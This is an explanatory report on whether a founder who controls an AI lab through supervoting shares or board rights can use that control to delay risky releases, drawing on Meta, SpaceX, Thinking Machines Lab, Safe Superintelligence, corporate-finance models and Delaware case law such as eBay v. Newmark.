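# Can a founder who controls an AI lab use that control to hold back?

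## What does it mean for one founder to control an AI lab?

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. Founder control means that one founder can outvote all of a company's other shareholders combined, or all of its other directors combined. Mark Zuckerberg has this control at Meta, and Elon Musk has it at SpaceX. Both companies develop advanced AI; SpaceX does so because it absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Some younger firms that work only on AI have reportedly given their founders similar powers.

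Founder control matters for AI safety because investors may push a lab not to slow down. Training large models is very expensive, and much of the money comes from investors who expect a return. If the lab withholds a profitable system that might be dangerous, they lose money or have to wait for it. A founder whom they can't outvote or remove could refuse to hurry. The clearest attempt to act on this idea is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, started in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe Superintelligence*. They promised to sell nothing until they had built superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

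Whether a founder can use control of an AI lab to hold back depends on the founder's character and on money, but first on the rules about who votes on what. Shareholders elect a company's directors, who together hire and fire the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Investors who want to overrule a reluctant chief executive therefore need control of the board, which requires shareholders' votes. Founding or running the company does not by itself protect someone from being fired. Sam Altman was both a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI when its board, with Sutskever's vote, fired him in November 2023. He returned a few days later.

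### How votes come apart from ownership

A person's economic stake is the fraction of the company's value that the person owns. If every share carries one vote, voting power equals economic stake, and a founder who has sold more than half the company can be outvoted on any decision. Supervoting shares carry several votes each, often ten, so a founder who holds them can have more voting power than economic stake. A company that has both supervoting shares and ordinary one-vote shares has a dual-class structure. The founder usually keeps the supervoting shares and sells the ordinary ones.

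Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, they have a majority of the votes when 10*f* > 1 − *f*, so *f* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%. In a company with 1,100 shares, a founder with 100 shares casts 1,000 votes, the same as everyone else combined, and a founder with 101 wins by 1,010 to 999. If the founder's shares carry *k* votes each, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so hundred-vote shares would let a founder keep a majority with just under 1% of the company.

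The 9.1% figure assumes that nobody else has supervoting shares. If co-founders or early investors hold some, the threshold rises, reaching one half if all shares are supervoting. Meta comes close to meeting that assumption. Its *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, shows that Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the ten-vote shares on 1 April 2026. Those shares gave him 60.8% of all votes and, going by the share counts, about 13.5% of the equity.

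Shareholders who object to this can do little by voting. Some have repeatedly proposed giving every Meta share one vote, and the proposal was on the ballot again for May 2026, with the board opposed. According to the backers' statement in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from an investor network's database, support among outside shareholders was 84% in 2024. Based on the distribution of votes in April 2026, 84% of outside shareholders' votes would be about a third of the total.

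Non-voting shares can further widen the gap between a founder's votes and his economic stake. In October 2026 Zuckerberg approved the creation of such a class, Class C, through seven holding companies that together had about 56.1% of the votes. A committee of independent directors had recommended the change first. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) informed the other shareholders of the decision and said that there would be no meeting and that they did not need to do anything. One stated purpose is to raise capital without diluting anyone's voting power (reducing their percentage of the votes by issuing new shares). Meta also plans to give every holder one Class C share for each share they already own. Zuckerberg could then sell all his Class C shares and give up roughly half his economic stake but none of his votes, though a separate agreement restricts when he may sell. Once a company can issue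 non-voting shares instead of voting ones, its founder can keep control with a stake below the 1/11 threshold.

A founder can also hold a right to appoint directors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a charter under which holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. That is five on a board of eight. Musk was to hold about 91.6% of Class B after the listing, so he picks those five, and his majority of the overall vote lets him pick the other three. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), whose members include large pension funds, pointed out in a letter to SpaceX that the appointment right is independent of the weighted votes and lasts as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could sell enough shares to lose his overall majority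 and still choose most of the board, provided he kept most of Class B. Only Class B holders can remove him as chairman, chief executive or director.

The charter also limits who can hold supervoting shares. A Class B share becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its holder sells it, with exceptions for family, trusts and the like, and SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities. Musk's share of the votes can therefore rise as other early holders sell, without any action by him. SpaceX expected to have about 5.70 billion Class B shares at the listing, and its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 5.33 billion on 15 October. If Musk has kept all the shares he had in June, his voting power has risen from about 82% to about 86%.

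Extra votes on the board itself are much rarer. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, described terms that The Information had reported for Thinking Machines Lab, the company of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The lab was then seven months old and negotiating to raise $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Murati would have one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined, so with four other directors she would have five votes. Greg Sands, a venture investor for 25 years, told Garfinkle that he had never seen such a clause until another deal that same month. He said that investors gain board seats as a company raises more rounds, until they outnumber the founders and independent directors, and that the clause lets the founder outvote them anyway.

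Under the reported deal, the founding team, which includes Murati, was also to receive shares with a hundred votes each. If her co-founders hold many of those shares, she could need their support to win a shareholder vote. Her reported control is strongest on the board.

### Who holds what

Sources differ on Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* gave him 85.1%, which matches the company's own figure for before the listing. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, gave him 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. For after the listing, the prospectus gives 84.4% in its ownership table, which counts 350 million shares that Musk could obtain by exercising options, and 82.4% on its cover, which excludes them. These differences would not change the outcome of any vote.

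No public document appears to set out SSI's share classes or board seats. Fortune (2024) quoted the founders' launch statement, which described the team, investors and business model as aligned with the company's goal. That may be a fair account of how they chose their backers, but it does not show who would prevail if the backers changed their minds. Sutskever's control is an inference from his position as chief executive and best-known founder, and from investors' willingness to fund a plan that offered them no products. It would be surprising if investors who accepted those terms had also kept the power to overrule him, but they may have.

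| Founder and company | As of | Voting power | Economic stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (with xAI), before the listing | 1 May 2026 | 85.1%, counting options | about 50%, counting options | SpaceX |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (with xAI), after the listing | June 2026, as projected | 84.4% counting options, 82.4% without | about 48% counting options, about 46% without | SpaceX |
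| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 1 April 2026 | 60.8% | about 13.5% | Meta |
| Mira Murati, Thinking Machines Lab | May 2025, deal under negotiation | on the board, all other votes plus one; 100-vote shares for the founding team | not reported | Garfinkle |
| Ilya Sutskever, SSI | no figures published | undisclosed; control is an inference | undisclosed | none |

The economic stakes of Musk and Zuckerberg are calculated from the share counts in their companies' filings. Musk's stake includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can vote now but will own outright only if SpaceX meets performance and other conditions. Without them, his stake after the listing is about 40%. Selling 555.6 million new shares in the listing at the expected price of $135 would raise about $75 billion and reduce his voting power only slightly, from 85.1% to 84.4% on the like-for-like count.

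The gap between the two columns also shows that a founder can control a decision without bearing all of the financial loss from it. If Zuckerberg makes a choice, whether cautious or reckless, that lowers Meta's value by $1 billion, he loses about $135 million and the other shareholders lose about $865 million.

### How investors press a founder they cannot outvote

Insulation is the protection of a company's decision-makers from removal or pressure by investors, and votes provide only part of it. Investors in private companies usually negotiate protective provisions, which are contract terms that let them veto specified decisions even when they lack the votes to block them. Typical provisions cover a sale of the company, changes to its charter, and new shares that rank ahead of theirs. Investors can't use these vetoes to make a founder release a product, but they can use them to apply pressure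 indirectly. A lab that holds a product back needs money from another source, and if existing investors can block the terms on which it raises that money, they can ask for something in return.

Investors can also decline to fund the lab. A company's runway is how long it can operate on the money it has, so a lab with $2 billion that spends $1 billion a year has two years. When the runway gets short, the founder has to persuade someone to invest, and that investor can set conditions. Garfinkle expects that a founder with a board vote like Murati's will have to earn it again over time. If a company's performance is mediocre, the investors in its next round will ask for more traditional terms. This is a problem for the argument that founder control permits caution, because a lab that withholds its best system may look to outsiders much like a lab that has nothing to sell.

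Venture investors also face time pressure, because a venture fund commonly lasts about ten years, after which its managers must return money to the people who supplied it. To do that, they need someone to buy their shares, most often through a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. Nnamdi Okike, another investor Garfinkle consulted, objected to Murati's reported terms because other directors would have no real part in deciding when to sell. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures could see why people might invest anyway. At worst, he reasoned, a company like Microsoft would pay a billion or two to hire the team, and investors would recover their capital through a liquidation preference, a right to be repaid first in a sale. But a founder with the deciding vote on the board could reject that sale.

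Shareholders in a listed company can leave more easily, since they can sell on any trading day. If they stay, their options depend on the company's rules, and SpaceX's rules give them few. Tully reports that they must take their claims to binding arbitration instead of court. A shareholder also needs 3% of the shares, worth about $45 billion at the valuation then expected, to sue directors on the company's behalf. Tully supposes that only Musk would own that much, though the prospectus indicates that funds linked to another insider, Antonio Gracias, hold about 3.8% between them. Gracias is one of the directors whom Class B shareholders elect. In May 2026 the California pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State objected to these rules in a letter to Musk, but the rules still appeared in the prospectus.

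### What counts as restraint

Restraint here means withholding, delaying or limiting something profitable because it might harm others. Founders and their companies often describe their decisions in such terms, so the word needs a test. A decision counts as restraint that founder control made possible if it meets four conditions:

1. Nobody could outvote the founder when the company made the decision.
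2. The company gave up something that investors valued, such as revenue, growth or a lead over rivals.
3. The reason was harm to others.
4. A company without such control would probably have acted otherwise.

The founder must have control when the decision is made, so the table gives dates. The sacrifice requirement excludes products that were not ready or that few people would have bought. The motive requirement excludes much more. Meta put 18% of its 2025 costs, about $21 billion, into Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. A founder who keeps funding a bet of that size is using his independence, but he is not protecting anyone from harm. Fear of a lawsuit or a fine is harder to classify, because the law may be what makes a company care about the harm. In those cases, the evidence has to show that the founder would have held back without the legal threat.

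The hardest part is establishing what the lab would have done without founder control, because nobody can rerun the decision under a different owner. The best available evidence is what similar companies did with similar products, and whether investors or directors argued for release. Labs protected from investor pressure in other ways are useful comparisons. In 2024, as Fortune described it, OpenAI had a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors such as Microsoft, while a nonprofit board kept control. Anthropic has a trust that elects directors. If labs like these withhold the same sort of system at about the same time, a founder's votes explain little of the decision to hold back.

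How long the restraint lasted also matters, though it is a measurement and not a fifth condition. A six-week delay costs a lab little money and is over before its investors can respond, but a three-year delay may outlast the lab's cash, in which case the founder will have had to raise more.

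## Why might a controlling founder be able to hold back when other labs cannot?

The argument for founder control as a safeguard has five premises:

1. Investors push AI labs to release systems early.
2. The push works because investors can remove or outvote the people who run the lab.
3. Founder control takes that power away.
4. The founder wants to be cautious.
5. Holding back makes a disaster less likely.

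Control means only that investors can no longer remove or outvote the founder. A founder with every vote could still want to move faster than the investors do.

### Why managers give in to impatient investors

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) presents a model in which managers who care about the share price sacrifice the company's future even though investors make no mistakes. Stein was answering the economist Michael Jensen, who argued in the 1980s that managers neglected the future when they cared too little about the share price, not too much. By Jensen's reasoning, if rushing out a dangerous model would lower an AI lab's long-run value, rational shareholders should mark its shares down, and a manager who cares about the share price should wait.

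In the model, a company's earnings each year have a lasting component and a temporary one, and nobody can tell them apart. Investors therefore use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. The manager can secretly raise this year's figure by borrowing from next year's, for instance by neglecting customers who will later leave. Borrowing *b* now reduces next year's earnings by *c*(*b*), and each additional dollar costs more than the last. The manager will sell a fraction π of their own shares at the current price and keep the rest. If *r* is the annual return that shareholders require, and α is the weight that investors give to current earnings in their forecasts, the manager goes on borrowing until

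*c*′(*b*) = (1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/*r*).

The left-hand side is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year. A manager who sells nothing (π = 0) stops borrowing when that cost reaches 1 + *r*, which is best for the company. If *r* is 10%, π is 10% and α is 0.5, the manager instead gives up about $1.83 next year to show one more dollar today, although anything above $1.10 is a loss for the company. Investors aren't fooled, because they expect the reported figures to be inflated and subtract the difference. But a manager who stopped inflating them would be worse off, because investors would subtract the usual amount from honest figures too.

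Safety work at an AI lab resembles the spending that managers cut in Stein's model. He assumed that outsiders cannot see these cuts, and he expected managers to cut visible investments, such as a new factory, less than hidden ones. Investors can see that a release is late, but they can't easily tell whether the lab spent the extra months testing for dangers or fixing its own mistakes.

The model also undermines the premise that investors exert pressure through their power to remove managers. Stein offered several reasons why a manager might care about today's share price, including that a takeover could force a sale at that price and that the company may need to issue new shares. Supervoting shares can prevent the takeover, but they do not remove the need for money. Stein observed that cash reserves protect managers much as takeover defences do.

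Young companies are a partial exception. When a firm's future depends on a product that does not exist yet, current earnings carry little information, so α is close to zero. Setting α to zero in the example above reduces the sacrifice from $1.83 to about $1.22. Stein repeated a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups that they didn't worry about current earnings until the earnings turned positive. This is a point in favour of SSI's "straight shot" at superintelligence, whoever has the votes, because a lab with no sales has no sales figures to inflate. But its investors will presumably judge it by something else, such as test results or the researchers it can hire, and a founder can chase those too.

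A more basic limit is that the managers Stein describes cut investments that would eventually have made shareholders richer. Relieving the pressure would make a manager more patient on shareholders' behalf, but it would give them no reason to protect strangers when doing so is unprofitable.

Investors in AI labs also differ in what they want. Weiss (2026) pointed out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that large technology companies and their venture arms are a critical group of backers, and that they often care less about financial returns than about early access to new technology or new markets for their own products. Such a backer may press for a release when a purely financial investor would be content to wait. By contrast, Abram Brown, an editor at The Information, hoped that SSI's backers saw their money as a philanthropic donation, since the company insisted on having no business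 plan. If they do, SSI needs little protection from them until it asks for more money.

### What control protects

Some founders are hard to remove even without a majority of the votes. Hamdani and Kastiel argued in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) that star chief executives have considerable power over boards that does not come from formal influence over who sits on them. Altman's return to OpenAI within days of his dismissal fits that description. But reputation is a weaker defence than a voting majority, because it depends on other people continuing to believe in the founder.

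*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) argues that many founders want control mainly to protect their plans from investors who lose faith partway through. Legal scholars had mostly assumed that founders want control so that they can enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. Outsiders cannot fully check a founder's plan. When it falls behind schedule, investors can't tell whether the cause is bad luck, incompetence or an obstacle that the founder is about to overcome, and even investors with the same information may disagree. They may close the business or replace the founder, unless the founder has enough control to continue despite their doubts.

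The main example is Henry Ford, who refused to release a car early. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to start selling cars at once, but Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and the investors eventually shut the company down. Investors also controlled his second company, and they replaced him with Henry Leland when he again resisted going straight into production. Ford kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, so nobody could rush him into production.

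Ford's case is about as close as business history comes to the situation the argument describes, and it supports the premise that control takes away investors' power to force a release. It is not evidence for restraint in the sense used here, because Ford was holding out for a better car, not a safer one. The investors were not obviously wrong either, since Leland renamed the second company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed.

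Goshen and Hamdani also described how investors can keep what they called de facto control without votes. Investors who pay in stages decide at each stage whether the business continues, even when the founder makes every other decision. The side with more bargaining power gets better terms, and founders do best when capital is plentiful or when their idea or record is especially attractive. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) similarly attributes the rise of listed companies dominated by their founders largely to the growth of private venture funding. With enough private money available, founders no longer had to dilute their stakes by raising capital on the stock market, so they often have control because investors were eager to fund them.

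### Control permits haste as readily as caution

Goshen and Hamdani defined a founder's "idiosyncratic vision" as a plan that the founder sincerely believes will earn more than the market rate of return, with the gains shared among all owners in proportion to their holdings. Fame, power, personal satisfaction and the welfare of people outside the company do not count. Their theory therefore does not justify using control to withhold a profitable system for the public's sake, though rushing out a system in the honest belief that it will earn above-market returns would fit the definition.

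A founder with control is no more likely to be cautious than one without it, and may be less likely. Founders who insist on control tend to be those most confident that they are right and their critics wrong. That confidence could equally lead a founder to resist a premature release or to dismiss a warning. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns of founders who pursue a costly and fanciful vision that increases their personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk. Even Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose founders wanted insulation from commercial pressure, says on its website that it plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

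A little algebra shows why the founder's character matters more as their economic stake shrinks. Let *G* be the amount that an immediate release would add to the company's value, after allowing for any losses the company itself would bear. The founder owns a fraction *s* of the company. Let *B* be what being first is worth to the founder personally, and *H* the weight that they put on harm to others, both in dollars. A founder who answers to nobody releases the system if

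*sG* + *B* > *H*.

The smaller a controlling founder's stake in the company, the less money they lose by acting on personal motives, whether concern about harm or a wish to be first. Suppose release would add $1 billion to the company's value, and the founder values avoiding the harm at $200 million and being first at nothing. A founder who owns half the company would lose $500 million by waiting, and so releases. One who owns a tenth would lose only $100 million, and so holds back. A small stake can also lead a founder to release when a larger one would not. Suppose instead that release would cost the company $1 billion, and the founder values being first at $200 million and avoiding the harm at $50 million. A founder who owns half would lose $500 million by releasing, and so waits. One who owns a tenth would lose $100 million, which with the $50 million harm is still less than the value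 of being first, and so releases.

Legal scholars have worried mostly that founders will use that freedom to take money from the other shareholders. Goshen and Hamdani noted that a controller with 20% of the equity can divert value from the owners of the other 80%, whereas one with 80% can take only from the remaining 20%. The temptation therefore grows as the controller's stake shrinks. The two scholars ranked dual-class companies highest both for the founder's freedom to pursue a vision and for the investors' risk of abuse. They considered ordinary majority ownership a reasonable compromise, because a founder must keep a large investment to keep control.

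The case for founder control also weakens over time. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, moved the debate from whether companies should be allowed to list with two classes of shares to what happens in the years after listing. A founder's unusual skill as a leader may justify the structure when the company lists, but it is a poor reason to leave the founder in charge for life, because markets and technologies change. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that supervoting shares expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller vote to extend them.

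Their concern was the company's value, but the same reasoning applies to judgements about danger. Someone who understands the risks of today's AI models may not understand those of models built fifteen years from now, and their heirs may understand even less. But an expiry date has a drawback for safety, because investors would regain power on a day fixed long in advance, however dangerous the lab's systems were by then.

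A founder who wants to be cautious still has to recognise the danger. Weiss distinguished a conflict of interest, where managers see a risk but put something else ahead of it, from a lack of competence, where they fail to see the risk or to deal with it well. Founders may be more competent in this sense than outside directors because they usually know the product better, which is a reason to leave the decision with them. That argument is less reassuring if rivals release similar systems anyway.

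### What the law allows

Minority shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue. American start-ups usually incorporate in Delaware, where directors and controlling shareholders owe the other shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. These duties forbid a controller from using the company for private gain at the minority's expense. A founder who gives up profit to benefit outsiders might therefore seem open to a lawsuit.

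In practice the exposure is small, because Delaware's courts judge most business decisions by the business judgment rule. As Chandler (2010) explained in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court presumes that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company, and it leaves their decision alone if any rational business purpose could explain it. Shareholders can defeat the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were not fully informed or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is much harder.

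Goshen and Hamdani would give controllers even more protection. In their view, investors who buy into a controlled company have agreed to give up the right to make business judgements, and courts should enforce that agreement even when every minority shareholder thinks the controller is hopelessly wrong. According to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance*, however, Delaware's judges have alternated between deferring to founders who run their companies and widening the definition of control so that they can review decisions for fairness.

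### eBay v. Newmark

Chandler, then chancellor of Delaware's Court of Chancery, had to decide what the two controlling shareholders of craigslist could do to protect a company that was not trying to make as much money as possible. Craig Newmark had started craigslist in 1995, and it had become the most widely used classified advertising website in the United States, with about 34 employees. Nearly all listings were free. The company charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York, and it sold no advertising space to other companies.

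Newmark and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, were happy with this arrangement, but the only other shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, was not. From 2002 Knowlton demanded that craigslist charge for more of its services, and he later threatened to sell his shares to a competitor. In August 2004 eBay bought his 28.4% stake for $32 million, of which Knowlton received $16 million and Newmark and Buckmaster $8 million each. Newmark then owned 42.6% and Buckmaster 29%. Neither had founder control in the sense used here, but they had agreed to vote together when electing directors, so the court treated them as a single controlling group.

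Their contract with eBay allowed it to compete with craigslist, at the price of losing its veto over various corporate decisions. In June 2007 eBay launched a rival classifieds site, Kijiji, in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked it to sell its stake, and it refused. On 1 January 2008, after six months of discussions with lawyers, they used their majority on the board to adopt three measures:

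- A rights plan, commonly known as a poison pill, would let shareholders buy new shares at a nominal price if eBay bought even a tiny number of additional shares, or if an outsider acquired 15%. It stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer.
- A staggered board meant that shareholders would elect one of the three directors each year instead of all three at once. eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director.
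- An offer of new shares gave each shareholder one new share for every five on which they granted craigslist a right of first refusal, meaning the right to buy before any outsider. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%, just below the 25% that it needed to guarantee itself a director under the old voting rules.

eBay sued. In September 2010, after a nine-day trial, Chandler cancelled the poison pill and the share offer but upheld the staggered board.

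He upheld the staggered board under the business judgment rule. Keeping a competitor out of confidential board meetings was a rational purpose, and Delaware law gives minority shareholders no right to a director. The share offer had to meet the stricter standard of entire fairness because Newmark and Buckmaster had approved it as directors and accepted it as shareholders.

Chandler judged the poison pill by the intermediate test that Delaware's courts apply to takeover defences. Directors must show that they reasonably perceived a threat to the company and responded proportionately. Newmark and Buckmaster said they feared that after their deaths eBay would buy shares from their heirs, take control and abandon craigslist's public-service culture. Chandler didn't believe them, and found that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. He also found that they had not seriously tried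 to prove that the culture increased profits for shareholders.

He also objected to the purpose itself. He accepted that Newmark and Buckmaster sincerely thought craigslist should not try to maximise shareholders' wealth, and he admired their wish to serve communities. But they had chosen to form a for-profit corporation and had accepted millions of dollars from eBay. Directors of such a corporation must promote its value for the benefit of its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. Newmark and Buckmaster could not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected that goal.

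eBay challenged the three defensive measures, not craigslist's free listings, and Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for anything, so the case did not establish that controlling shareholders must maximise profit. He remarked that Newmark and Buckmaster could preserve the culture for as long as they remained majority shareholders, which was one of his reasons for thinking the pill unnecessary. But they could not use the pill to bind whoever owned the company after them. For an AI lab organised as an ordinary Delaware corporation, this suggests that a controlling founder has wide freedom to be cautious while in control, but much less freedom to make that caution permanent.

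### Why a delayed release is easier to defend

A founder can usually delay a dangerous AI model without saying that shareholders come second. The model might expose the lab to lawsuits, lead governments to restrict it, or drive away customers, and avoiding any of these would be a rational business purpose. Chandler wrote that concern for people other than shareholders must eventually lead to value for shareholders, but that under the business judgment rule a court will not question a rational judgment about how it does so. Weiss concluded that directors of ordinary Delaware corporations can already consider safety whenever they can plausibly justify doing so as good for shareholders in the long term.

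Lawsuits of this kind are also rare among start-ups. Weiss attributes this to Silicon Valley's norms, under which investors who sue a founder damage their own reputations. A company can protect itself further by having shareholders promise in advance not to sue.

However, the commercial justification can fail when the possible harm is larger than the company's value. For example, a lab worth $30 billion might be able to gain $1 billion by releasing a model now, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. Shareholders can lose at most $30 billion, so their expected loss is $300 million, and releasing the model still gives them an expected net gain of $700 million. A founder who held back in this case would be putting other people before shareholders.

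A court is unlikely to do that calculation, because nobody knows the probabilities, and a founder who cites fear of ruin would almost certainly win. The risk comes from telling investors that release would make them richer and that the lab is refusing for humanity's sake. A founder who said this would sound much like Newmark and Buckmaster, and a minority shareholder could offer the statement as evidence of bad faith. eBay never challenged the free listings themselves, so the case does not settle whether such a suit would succeed.

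This makes it harder to identify restraint from the outside, because founders' public explanations are weak evidence of why they held back. Founders who hold back for other people's sake have a legal reason to describe the decision as good business, and those who do so for business reasons have an obvious motive to describe it as altruism.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

A lab can reduce the legal doubt by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, so its directors can say openly that they accepted a lower return for the sake of safety. The form would have suited Newmark and Buckmaster, but Delaware did not offer it until 2013.

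The public benefit corporation form protects a cautious founder better than it restrains a reckless one. Directors must weigh the public purpose but need not put it first. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so members of the public who might be harmed cannot. A founder who controls both the board and the shareholder vote can usually amend the charter to remove the purpose. Weiss thought the practical gain was modest, since directors of ordinary corporations already have most of the discretion they need, and doubted that any formal structure could resist pressure from whoever supplied a lab's money and computing power.

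A government can ask a company to do more than balance competing interests. Delaware's attorney general said in October 2025 that OpenAI had committed to a governance structure requiring "primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). She had negotiated with the company at length and said she would hold it to that commitment, whereas a founder's own votes create no such obligation.

It is unclear whether SSI is an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation. Its full name, Safe Superintelligence Inc., does not settle the question, because Delaware does not require public benefit corporations to identify themselves as such in their names. Even if SSI is an ordinary corporation, its promise to sell nothing before superintelligence would be easy to defend, because the founders announced the plan at the start and a company may reasonably skip small products to pursue an enormously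 valuable one. The legal difficulty would come if SSI built a superintelligence that it could sell at a great profit and Sutskever decided that nobody should have it.

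## What did Safe Superintelligence promise, and what has it done?

As far as outsiders can tell, SSI has not yet built a superintelligence, so Sutskever has not had the chance to refuse to sell one. By early December 2026, two and a half years after its launch, SSI had released no model, product or research paper. It had raised billions of dollars, turned down a buyer, lost a co-founder and qualified its original plan.

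### The promise of June 2024

Sutskever announced SSI a month after leaving OpenAI. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, he used "safe" to mean something like nuclear safety rather than the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which is mostly content moderation.

The founding statement of Safe Superintelligence Inc. promised "one goal and one product". The founders wrote that the company's business model meant safety, security and progress were all "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They attributed this insulation to having nothing to sell, and did not mention votes, board seats or limits on investors' rights. They expected it to help progress as well as safety, since a lab without product cycles can spend all its time on research.

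A lab with no customers can't lose any to a rival, but it also has no income, so it depends on investors for all its money.

### $3 billion without a product

In September 2024 SSI raised $1 billion from the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel, and from NFDG, a partnership between the investor Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Gross was then SSI's chief executive, so he part-owned one of its backers. According to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024), the money was all cash. None of it was in cloud credits, which a lab can spend only on the issuer's computers, so SSI could choose its own computing supplier.

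Gross told Reuters what the investors had agreed to (Business Day, 2024). He said SSI wanted backers who supported the straight shot, and in particular "a couple of years" of research and development before it brought its product to market. This commitment is weaker than the one in June, because Gross gave a rough date, whereas the founders had promised to wait for superintelligence however long it took. Two years after the interview was September 2026.

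Capital Brief described SSI as a traditional for-profit business, in contrast to OpenAI's more complex structure. If that is right, no nonprofit above SSI can overrule its investors or founder. SSI could still be a public benefit corporation.

SSI's first funding round valued it at $5 billion, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. In April 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*, which cites the Financial Times for the valuation. Two months earlier, Fortune (2025) had put Anthropic's valuation at around $60 billion, so investors now valued SSI at about half as much as a leading lab with products on the market.

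The venture firm Greenoaks led the second round, and Alphabet and Nvidia reportedly joined it (Shanthi M, 2025, *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*). Both companies sell computing power to AI labs, and Alphabet's subsidiary Google also builds competing models. They are the kind of strategic investor Weiss described.

### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

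Meta tried to buy SSI in mid-2025. Sutskever later said that he turned down the offer and that Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross left SSI on 29 June and went to Meta. According to Sutskever, Gross was the only person from SSI to do so, and the move brought him a lot of money that he could spend soon.

On 3 July Sutskever published a message to staff and investors, which appears in SSI's *Updates* (2025). He was now formally chief executive, and Daniel Levy, the third founder, was president. The technical team would "continue" to report to Sutskever. He acknowledged rumours that companies wanted to buy SSI and said it would see its work through. He also told them, "We have the compute, we have the team". (Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models.)

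The refusal of Meta's approach is the best public evidence that Sutskever controls SSI. Gross was chief executive at the time, yet Sutskever described the refusal as his own decision, so his authority probably didn't depend on holding that title. But he may have been describing a board decision that others supported, and nobody has published any vote.

The refusal also denied investors a chance to sell. Nobody has disclosed Meta's price, but at $32 billion the backers from September 2024 would have made about six times their money in nine months, before dilution. They may not have wanted to sell if they expected SSI to be worth far more later. Sutskever did not say that he refused because a sale would endanger anyone. Rejecting Meta kept the straight shot possible and is evidence of SSI's independence, but it doesn't show restraint.

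### "Maybe"

Sutskever said little in public about SSI's plans until November 2025, when he gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). Asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He saw merit in the plan because it was pleasant not to be affected by daily market competition, but he gave two reasons why SSI might change course. The practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time to build. The other was that he saw great value in having the best and most powerful AI out in the world, affecting it.

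The practical reason is serious because he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman. If it took close to 20 years, the venture funds that backed SSI early would reach the end of their usual ten-year terms long before there was a product.

Patel then asked why building a superintelligence directly would be better than releasing weaker systems that the public could get used to. Sutskever argued both sides. In favour of building it directly, he said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, and that it would be nice to stay out of the market until ready. Against it, he said that people need to see powerful AI because descriptions do not convey it. An essay about what AI will do may be interesting, he said, but watching an AI do those things is "incomparable".

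Patel's bigger objection was that he couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made the end product safe mostly by thinking about it in advance. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mainly because people used the planes and the software, noticed failures and fixed them.

Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that plans differ only in what a lab releases first. He also said SSI might produce something like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, rather than the finished, all-knowing system that the word "superintelligence" suggests. It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job, so deployment would include a period of trial and error.

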